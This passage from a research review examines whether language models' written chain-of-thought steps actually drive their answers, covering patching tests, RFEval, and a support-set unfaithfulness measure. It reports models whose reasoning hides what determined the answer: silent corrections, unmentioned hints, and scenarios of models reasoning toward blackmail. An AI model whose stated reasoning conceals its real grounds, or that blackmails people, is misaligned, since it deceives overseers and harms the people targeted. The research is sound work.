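For comparison, they ran the more common behavioural test on the same puzzles and steps. They replaced the written word "Norv" with "Pell", cut off the text after it and let the model continue. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba.

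| What the researchers changed | Answers that switched to the predicted one (%) |
|---|---|
| The written name in a step | 88.2 |
| The step's vectors at layer 8 of 36 | 76.9 |
| The vectors of the corresponding fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Vectors at a random position | 11.3 |

Qwen3-4B solved 224 of 250 puzzles in the required format. Each puzzle had two to six steps, which gave 851 patched steps in total. Inserting vectors after the model had answered changed nothing, as expected. The success rate was high for steps and low for random positions, which is strong evidence that the written steps usually affect the answer on this task.

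Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane emphasise the gap between the first two rows. On matched items, the behavioural test scored 11.4 points higher than the patching test. Only the text change produced the predicted answer in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The gap narrowed from 20.2 points on two-step puzzles, the easiest, to 6.6 points on six-step puzzles. They conclude that behavioural tests overstate how much the answer depends on the reasoning, and that researchers should treat scores from these tests as upper bounds.

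But the patch may also understate the dependence. Inserting vectors at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, whereas changing the written word removes it from every layer. The success rate falls steadily as the patch moves to higher layers, from 78.3% at layer 4 to 76.9% at layer 8, and the effect disappears by layer 20, as expected if later tokens had already attended to the name in lower layers. Even patching the prompt, which contains the fact that settles the answer, worked only 83% of the time. Taking that rate as the maximum, patching the steps achieved about 93% of the possible effect (the paper gives 96%).

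The researchers object that in a behavioural test, the model may only be rereading its altered text. But for a written chain of thought, rereading is the dependence that matters, since a model whose answer changes because it reads "Pell" in step 1 is using step 1.

A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied less on its steps. At its best layer, 54.8% of patches produced the predicted answer, compared with 67.6% of changes to the text. Its patching score fell from 68.4% on two-step puzzles to 29.7% on six-step ones, while the larger model's stayed between 75% and 79%. Only 120 of the smaller model's runs were usable, and two models from one family are too few to show that dependence on written steps grows with size. The puzzles also make each step necessary for the next, whereas in ordinary mathematics a model can often reach a result by several routes.

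### Where in the chain a step matters

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested individual steps on more familiar problems. They put an error in one step, removed everything after it, and measured the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. Their score is the percentage by which the error reduced that lead. A score of 100 means the lead disappeared, and a negative score means it grew.

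On GSM8K, both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B scored above 96. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Llama scored 84.3 and DeepSeek-Coder 20.6. Gemma 2 9B answered 99.0% of the PrOntoQA questions correctly but scored −52.5, which means that errors in its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. All three models are old and small, but Gemma clearly gave answers that appeared reasoned and did not need the reasoning.

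Errors had their greatest effect 70–85% of the way through the chain, a peak that Ye and colleagues call a "reasoning horizon". Later steps had little effect or even a negative one. However, some decline after a peak is true by definition, and the design changes two things at once, because introducing an error in an early step also removes most of the chain. Keeping the later steps would separate the effect of the error from the effect of the missing text.

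### Giving the model a wrong argument

RFEval, a benchmark from Han and colleagues, tests the reasoning as a whole. It contains 7,186 questions from seven areas, including mathematics, code, law and scientific paper review. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that leads to a particular wrong answer. The researchers place this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning and let the model continue. They count only cases where the argument opposes the position the model took without it, because otherwise an unchanged answer would be uninformative.

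A model passes a question only if its outputs are coherent both with and without the inserted argument, and the argument changes the position of its later reasoning or its answer. Most failures were incoherent outputs after the insertion, in which the model typically corrected the flawed argument without mentioning it. Models from the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families tended to become incoherent late, between their reasoning and their explanation or answer. GPT-oss and Mistral's Magistral-Small often became incoherent at the start, where their own reasoning first departed from the inserted argument.

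Overall faithfulness scores ranged from 73.3% for Qwen3-32B to 26.1% for Magistral-Small. Larger models did not reliably score higher, since GPT-oss-120B scored 27.5% and GPT-oss-20B 32.1%. After the researchers adjusted for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Models did worst on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and best on legal questions (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that a mathematical error forces a model to correct itself, which gives it more opportunities to do so silently, while a legal argument can reach several defensible conclusions.

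The paper's formula requires the flawed argument to change the model's position or its answer. A model that points out the exact mistake and returns to its original answer therefore fails, even though its output is coherent and its explanation honest. This means some low scores may reflect resistance to bad arguments. Silent corrections are still a fault, because the text argues for one answer and the model gives another. But RFEval tests only whether the reasoning as a whole affects what follows, so it can't show whether a particular link between steps is right.

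### How training can weaken the link

Han and colleagues also compared versions of the same model at different stages of training. MiMo-7B's RFEval score fell from 60.1% after supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) to 46.3% after further reinforcement learning, and Olmo-3-7B's fell from 61.4% to 50.9%. They suggest the scores fell because the reinforcement learning rewarded right answers and proper format, but not agreement between reasoning and answer. Reinforcement learning does not always lower the score much, since MiMo scored 58.7% after reinforcement learning alone, close to the base model's 59.3%.

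The modulo-97 experiments by Wang and colleagues show how the link can weaken even without a reward. Their small transformers learned to use the written step or to skip it, depending on errors in the training data. The researchers also tracked single models through training. In one run, they corrupted 1% of the questions and 10% of the written steps, while the answers stayed correct. The model went through four phases:

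| Phase | What the model does | Prediction for 2 × 9 − 19 when the written step is 30 − 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Puts operators and arrows in the right places | – |
| Stepwise | Computes the answer from the written step | 11 |
| Mixed | Compares the step with the question | All 97 numbers about equally likely |
| Skip-step | Computes the answer from the question | 96 |

During the mixed phase, the model's uncertainty rose even though its training loss kept falling. Its internal vectors also differed more between consistent and inconsistent chains. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a simple form of self-checking that the model developed without any examples of it.

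A model's final phase depended on how reliable the questions were relative to the written steps. When 10% of each contained errors, the model stayed in the mixed phase. When 10% of the questions but only 1% of the steps contained errors, it stayed stepwise. Wang and colleagues warn that prolonged training on worked solutions may make models less faithful, but their results suggest that this happens mainly when the steps are less reliable than the questions.

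They also tested whether models take shortcuts, using arithmetic modulo 38 with expressions such as (a − b) × c. When c is 0, 2 or 19, the answer is easier to guess without the intermediate step. They replaced the result of a − b in the written step with a random number and counted how often the answer stayed the same. They conclude that models skip the step more often when a shortcut is available.

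However, this test does not isolate skipping. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever the step contains, and if c is 19, half of all replacements leave the answer unchanged. A model that always used the written step would therefore keep its answer about 52% of the time on the shortcut problems and 8% on the full set. The paper's supporting measure, which counts right answers that follow wrong steps, has the same problem. To test whether an answer depends on a step, researchers need a replacement that would change the answer of any model that used the step.

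## How much a model relies on steps outside the stated support

Blocking or deleting one step shows whether it matters to a later step, but most steps in a chain depend a little on everything before them. Liu and colleagues measure how much of that dependence goes through the stated support. They use the text to find a support set for each step, then compare the model's predictions given only that set with its predictions given everything it wrote earlier. If the other steps hardly change the predictions, the stated support accounts for most of the model's dependence on its own text.

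### Finding a support set for each step

The reasoning model writes numbered steps, each with a subgoal, reasoning and a result, followed by a final answer. A second model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the question and the solution. For each step and the final answer, it picks a support set from the earlier steps, taking the question as given. As in PARC, a language model judges which steps form the minimal set instead of searching for it exactly.

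For a correct version of the example about pens and notebooks, the list might look like this:

```
step 1   6 × 12 = 72 pens      support: none, the question is enough
step 2   72 × $2 = $144        support: step 1
step 3   5 × $3 = $15          support: none, the question is enough
step 4   $144 + $15 = $159     support: steps 2 and 3
answer   $159                  support: step 4
```

### Three predictions for the same step

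The reasoning model then processes each finished step again in three contexts, without generating new text. The first context contains the question and all earlier steps, the second contains the question and the support set, and the third contains only the question. At each token in the step, the researchers record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, given the context and the part of the step before that token.

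They compare these predictions using D, the same KL divergence as in the attention-blocking tests. D grows as two sets of probabilities differ more, and swapping the two sets changes its value.

```
D1  =  Σ D( p with full history ‖ p with support set )        over the tokens of the step
D2  =  Σ D( p with support set ‖ p with no earlier steps )    over the tokens of the step

unfaithfulness  =  D1 / (D1 + D2)
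```

D1, the dependence beyond the support, measures how much the other steps change the model's predictions once it has the support set. D2, the dependence through the support, measures how much the support set changes the predictions compared with the question alone. Liu and colleagues score a whole chain by adding up D1 and D2 over all the steps and the answer before dividing. They also report the score for the final answer alone.

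Suppose step 4 consisted of a single token, "159", and we treat all other tokens as one alternative. The model gives "159" a probability of 0.95 with the full history, 0.85 with steps 2 and 3, and 0.30 with only the question:

```
D1  =  0.95 × ln(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.15)  =  0.051
D2  =  0.85 × ln(0.85/0.30) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.70)  =  0.654

unfaithfulness  =  0.051 / (0.051 + 0.654)  =  7%
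```

Most of the dependence is on steps 2 and 3. If the probability with the support set were only 0.50, D1 would be 0.495, D2 would be 0.087, and unfaithfulness would be 85%. The model would be getting most of its confidence from step 1, which step 4 does not directly depend on.

If all three probabilities were 0.95, D1 and D2 would both be 0 and the step would have no score. This happens when a model works out the answer from the question and ignores its own steps, as the skip-step transformers did in the modulo-97 experiments by Wang and colleagues. Such an answer adds almost nothing to either total, so a chain can get a low unfaithfulness score even though its answer did not depend on it. D1 + D2 shows how much dependence there is between steps, and the score shows whether that dependence follows the stated links.

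Steps with an empty support set cause the opposite problem. For step 3, keeping only the support set leaves the same text as removing all earlier steps, so D2 is 0 and any influence from earlier steps gives the step a score of 100% unfaithful. That influence can be harmless. For example, a step about pens can make it easier for the model to predict that the next subgoal will be about notebooks. The extractor chooses support only for a step's result, but the score also covers the wording of the step's subgoal and reasoning.

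### A circle with two routes to its area

Liu and colleagues give the actual values for a MATH question that asks for the area of the region defined by x² + y² − 7 = 2y − 8x + 1. The model, Qwen3-30B, rearranges the equation, completes the square, finds the radius and computes an area of 25π. For each step after the first, the extractor lists the previous step as the support.

| Part of the solution | D1 | D2 | Unfaithfulness (%) |
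|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: (x + 4)² + (y − 1)² = 25 | 0 | 63.6 | 0 |
| Step 3: the radius is 5 | 3.77 | 25.0 | 13.1 |
| Step 4: the area is 25π | 2.77 | 39.8 | 6.5 |
| Answer: 25π | 0.000001 | 4.17 | 0.00003 |
| Whole chain | 6.54 | 133 | 4.7 |

Step 2 gets a perfect score by definition, because step 1 is both its support and the only step before it. Step 4 has two possible support sets, {step 3} and {step 2}, because the area is π times the radius squared and the equation in step 2 already gives the radius squared as 25. The definition uses only one of these sets, so relying on step 2 counts as unfaithful even though step 2 is a good reason. The electrician's measurement would cause the same problem in the pipe example.

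### Hints that the model must not mention

To test the measure, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B private information along with the question and told it that it could use the information but must not reveal it. In one version, the information was an expert's endorsement of the answer the model had given without a hint. In another, it was the subgoals of the model's earlier solution, presented as a reference outline. They expected the first hint to make the answer less faithful and the second to affect the whole chain.

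| Questions | Score | No hint (%) | Hidden answer (%) | Hidden subgoals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.14 | 5.01 | 3.40 |
| MATH | Whole chain | 17.65 | 17.24 | 18.92 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | Answer | 2.93 | 6.21 | 4.04 |
| Omni-MATH-2 (harder mathematics) | Whole chain | 19.69 | 19.61 | 20.51 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (facts from several articles) | Answer | 5.45 | 7.73 | 6.08 |
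| 2WikiMultiHopQA (facts from several articles) | Whole chain | 25.97 | 24.22 | 32.84 |

The scores moved as expected. The standard errors are about 0.3 to 0.5 points, so the hidden answer has a clear effect on all three datasets. The hidden subgoals have a large effect on 2WikiMultiHopQA but a small one on the two mathematics sets.

In the circle problem, the hints raised the unfaithfulness scores while the visible solution stayed almost the same, with four valid steps and the same support sets. The hidden answer raised the score for the answer from almost zero to 12.5% and the score for the whole chain from 4.7% to 17.2%, although on average it did not raise the whole-chain score.

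However, these tests do not show that the model used the hints. Both hints came from its own earlier solution, so it would probably have reached the same answer without them. The hints may also distort the score. Its definition includes the question in all three texts, and the hint is next to the question. If the hint was also there during scoring, the model could predict the answer without any steps, which would lower D2. Suppose the three probabilities in our example rise to 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95. D1 falls from 0.051 to 0.003, but D2 falls even further, to 0.012, so unfaithfulness rises from 7% to 20% even though the answer depends less on steps outside its support. Reporting D1 and D2 separately for the hinted runs would show whether this happened, but Liu and colleagues do so only for the unhinted circle solution.

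In a third hint, the researchers told the model that its original answer was definitely wrong, and they scored only the cases where it then changed its answer. This is a better test because the model's output was deterministic, so the added text must have caused the change. For Qwen3-30B, the differences were too small to rule out chance. For Ministral 3 8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the answer's unfaithfulness rose from 14.8% to 32.6% and the whole chain's from 22.1% to 32.1%.

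### Uncertain answers and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues also compared unfaithfulness with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For Qwen3-30B, the correlation between an answer's unfaithfulness and its entropy was 0.64 on MATH, 0.80 on Omni-MATH-2 and 0.60 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Four other comparisons, with Ministral and Llama models on MATH and 2WikiMultiHopQA, gave weaker correlations, from 0.33 to 0.39. The whole-chain score had little relation to the answer's entropy.

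Part of this link may come from the mathematics. If a model is almost certain of the same answer with the full history and with the support set, D1 must be close to 0, as it was for the circle. When the model is uncertain, the two predictions can differ more. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* found a similar problem with a related measure, the divergence between a model's answers with and without access to the question. In a model trained to repair code, that divergence varied strongly with the answer's entropy, so it did not cleanly measure reliance on a shortcut.

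The correlation between unfaithfulness and uncertainty also weakens or reverses in earlier steps, so unfaithfulness is not a general sign that the model is unsure. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, the correlation was 0.39 for the answer, 0.11 for steps that directly support it, and −0.48 for steps at least four links away from it.

Unfaithfulness scores don't reliably distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Cliff's delta is the probability that a random wrong answer has a higher score than a random right one, minus the probability of the reverse. For the unfaithfulness of Qwen3-30B's answers, delta was −0.12 on both mathematics sets and 0.25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. For the unfaithfulness of the whole chain, the signs were reversed, with deltas of 0.19 and 0.15 on the mathematics sets and −0.18 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

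This lack of a consistent link is mildly reassuring, because a measure of faithfulness should not just measure ability. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the two were hard to separate. When Bentham and colleagues adjusted a faithfulness measure for models' bias towards particular answer choices, the adjusted measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74). But they tested three families of models, while Liu and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from one model at a time.

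Wrong answers tended to have a higher D2 in Qwen3-30B, with deltas of 0.53, 0.25 and 0.42. This may be because the model gets easy questions right more often and can often predict their answers without its steps, which keeps D2 low. The pattern was weaker in other models.

### Training the model to rely on its support

Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce unfaithfulness through training. Their starting point is rejection sampling fine-tuning, in which the model answers each training question once and then trains on its own responses that reached the right answer. The standard version maximises the log probability of those responses given the full history. The faithfulness version also rewards the model for predicting each step from its support set alone:

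```
(1 − α) × log p(full history)  +  α × log p(support sets)

   =  log p(full history)  −  α × log [ p(full history) / p(support sets) ]
```

Here p is the probability of the whole response, and the second line rearranges the first. Its last term is large when the full history predicts the response much better than the support sets do, so for a small α, training approximately penalizes D1. This avoids computing a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at every token. The penalty is weak, since α ranged from 0.0005 to 0.005. It also applies to D1, while the reported score is D1 / (D1 + D2), so the score may not improve if D2 also falls.

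A joint version first removes from the training text any steps that have no path to the answer, then applies the faithfulness objective to the rest. In one MATH problem, a function satisfies f(x) + f(2x) + f(2 − x) + f(x + 1) = x, and the question asks for f(0). Substituting 0 and 1 for x is enough to find that f(0) = −1/4, but the model also substituted 2 and −1. Those two steps have no path to the answer, yet they accounted for 32% of the total D1 + D2. The paper calls this share inefficiency.

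The next table gives the whole-chain results for Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, after one round of training.

| Training | MATH unfaithfulness (%) | MATH accuracy (%) | Omni-MATH-2 unfaithfulness (%) | Omni-MATH-2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.26 | 75.7 | 22.05 | 34.3 |
| Standard | 19.77 | 78.2 | 22.10 | 35.9 |
| Faithfulness | 19.66 | 78.5 | 21.83 | 35.9 |
| Joint | 18.25 | 78.8 | 20.85 | 35.9 |

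On MATH, all three kinds of training left the model less faithful than before by this measure. The faithfulness objective improved on standard training by 0.11 points on MATH and 0.27 on Omni-MATH-2, far less than the standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7. The joint version did better, undoing about 60% of the increase in reliance on outside steps on MATH. On Omni-MATH-2 it ended 1.2 points below the starting level, although that difference could also be chance.

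Further runs on MATH suggest that the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, mattered as much as the objective. With a rate five times lower, the joint version scored between 16.92% and 17.30%, back at the starting level. With a rate twice as high, it scored between 19.67% and 20.05%, no better than standard training. The faithfulness objective beat standard training in six of nine settings and did worse in three. At the highest rate, increasing α made the model less faithful, although the penalty is meant to make it more faithful.

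It is unclear why the joint version works better. Deleting useless steps could alone lower the unfaithfulness score, because those steps often have empty support sets and so count as entirely unfaithful. But in Qwen3-30B, training on the shortened solutions without the faithfulness objective left unfaithfulness at 19.38%, compared with 19.35% after standard training. Standard training doesn't always raise the score. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it lowered the unfaithfulness of Ministral 3 3B from 27.4% to 22.0%, and the faithfulness objective lowered it by only another 0.3 points. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the objective's improvements are modest.

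*Faithfulness as Information Flow* uses training to address a different fault, the shortcut from question to answer, which D1 can miss. In its most successful method, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the weight updates during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters this way on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. It followed them about as often as a normally trained model did, but its reasoning reflected the hint in about 90% of the responses that followed one. In the normally trained model, that share fell as training went on.

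### Does the score depend on who draws the graph?

The division between D1 and D2 depends on the support sets, so a different extractor could change the scores. Liu and colleagues repeated the extraction on MATH with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The three extractors agreed on most links, with pairwise F1 between 92% and 95%. Their whole-chain unfaithfulness scores for the same responses were 19.2%, 19.8% and 20.9%.

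That range of 1.7 points is larger than the 1.27-point effect of the hidden subgoals on MATH. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the extractor, that effect shrank to 0.17 points, from 19.67% to 19.84%. The effect of the hidden answer remained, with the answer's unfaithfulness rising from 2.82% to 4.84%. Liu and colleagues describe the results as consistent with their conclusions, which is fair for the hidden answer but not for the subgoals. Agreement between extractors also doesn't show that their links are right, since language models can make the same mistakes. Comparing the links with human labels, as the PARC and ReasoningFlow papers did, would be a stronger check.

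The required format affects the score more than the extractor does. When Qwen3-30B could format its MATH solutions freely, and DeepSeek V4 Pro divided them into steps afterwards, the answer's unfaithfulness was 9.18% without the hidden answer and 18.47% with it. The hidden answer again raised the score, but the score without it was about three times as high as before. The measure is therefore better for comparing conditions within one set-up than for describing a model as, say, 3% unfaithful.

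### Deleted steps and hidden causes

Removing steps also produces texts that the model would not normally write. Step 4 of the pen example would directly follow the question and refer to $144 without any earlier explanation of that figure. The model's predictions may change because the text is strange, not because they depended on the missing information. In theory, the comparison should average over all the steps the model might have written in the gap. Liu and colleagues approximate this by deleting the steps, as earlier research on other tasks did. Their checks with other extractors and free-form solutions don't test the approximation, because they all delete steps in the same way.

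Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* that unnatural edits can be misleading. They took scenarios in which models reason towards blackmail and inserted sentences that might discourage it, such as expressions of doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other chains of thought had average effects near zero. Sentences the model generated itself at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail completely. These edits were insertions, so the result may not apply to deletions. But it suggests improving D1 and D2 by having the model write new steps to fill the gap and averaging its predictions over many attempts.

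Even a perfect version of the measure would describe only a model's predictions, not the computation behind them. A model may use step 1 when it is available but predict step 4 just as well without it, perhaps by recalculating the number of pens. D1 would then be 0 even though the model used step 1, which is outside the stated support.

A hidden influence can also act through the choice of steps. Macar and colleagues collected 40 chains in which a model gave a wrong answer suggested by a hint but never mentioned the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each chain into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small decisions about what to write. Each step in such a chain could still depend mainly on its stated support, so D1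 could stay low even though the hint determined the final answer.

Researchers could test how closely the score follows internal causes by combining it with the patching method that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used on their name puzzles. This would mean replacing the internal vectors of a step outside the support set and checking whether later steps with a high D1 change more often than those with a low D1.
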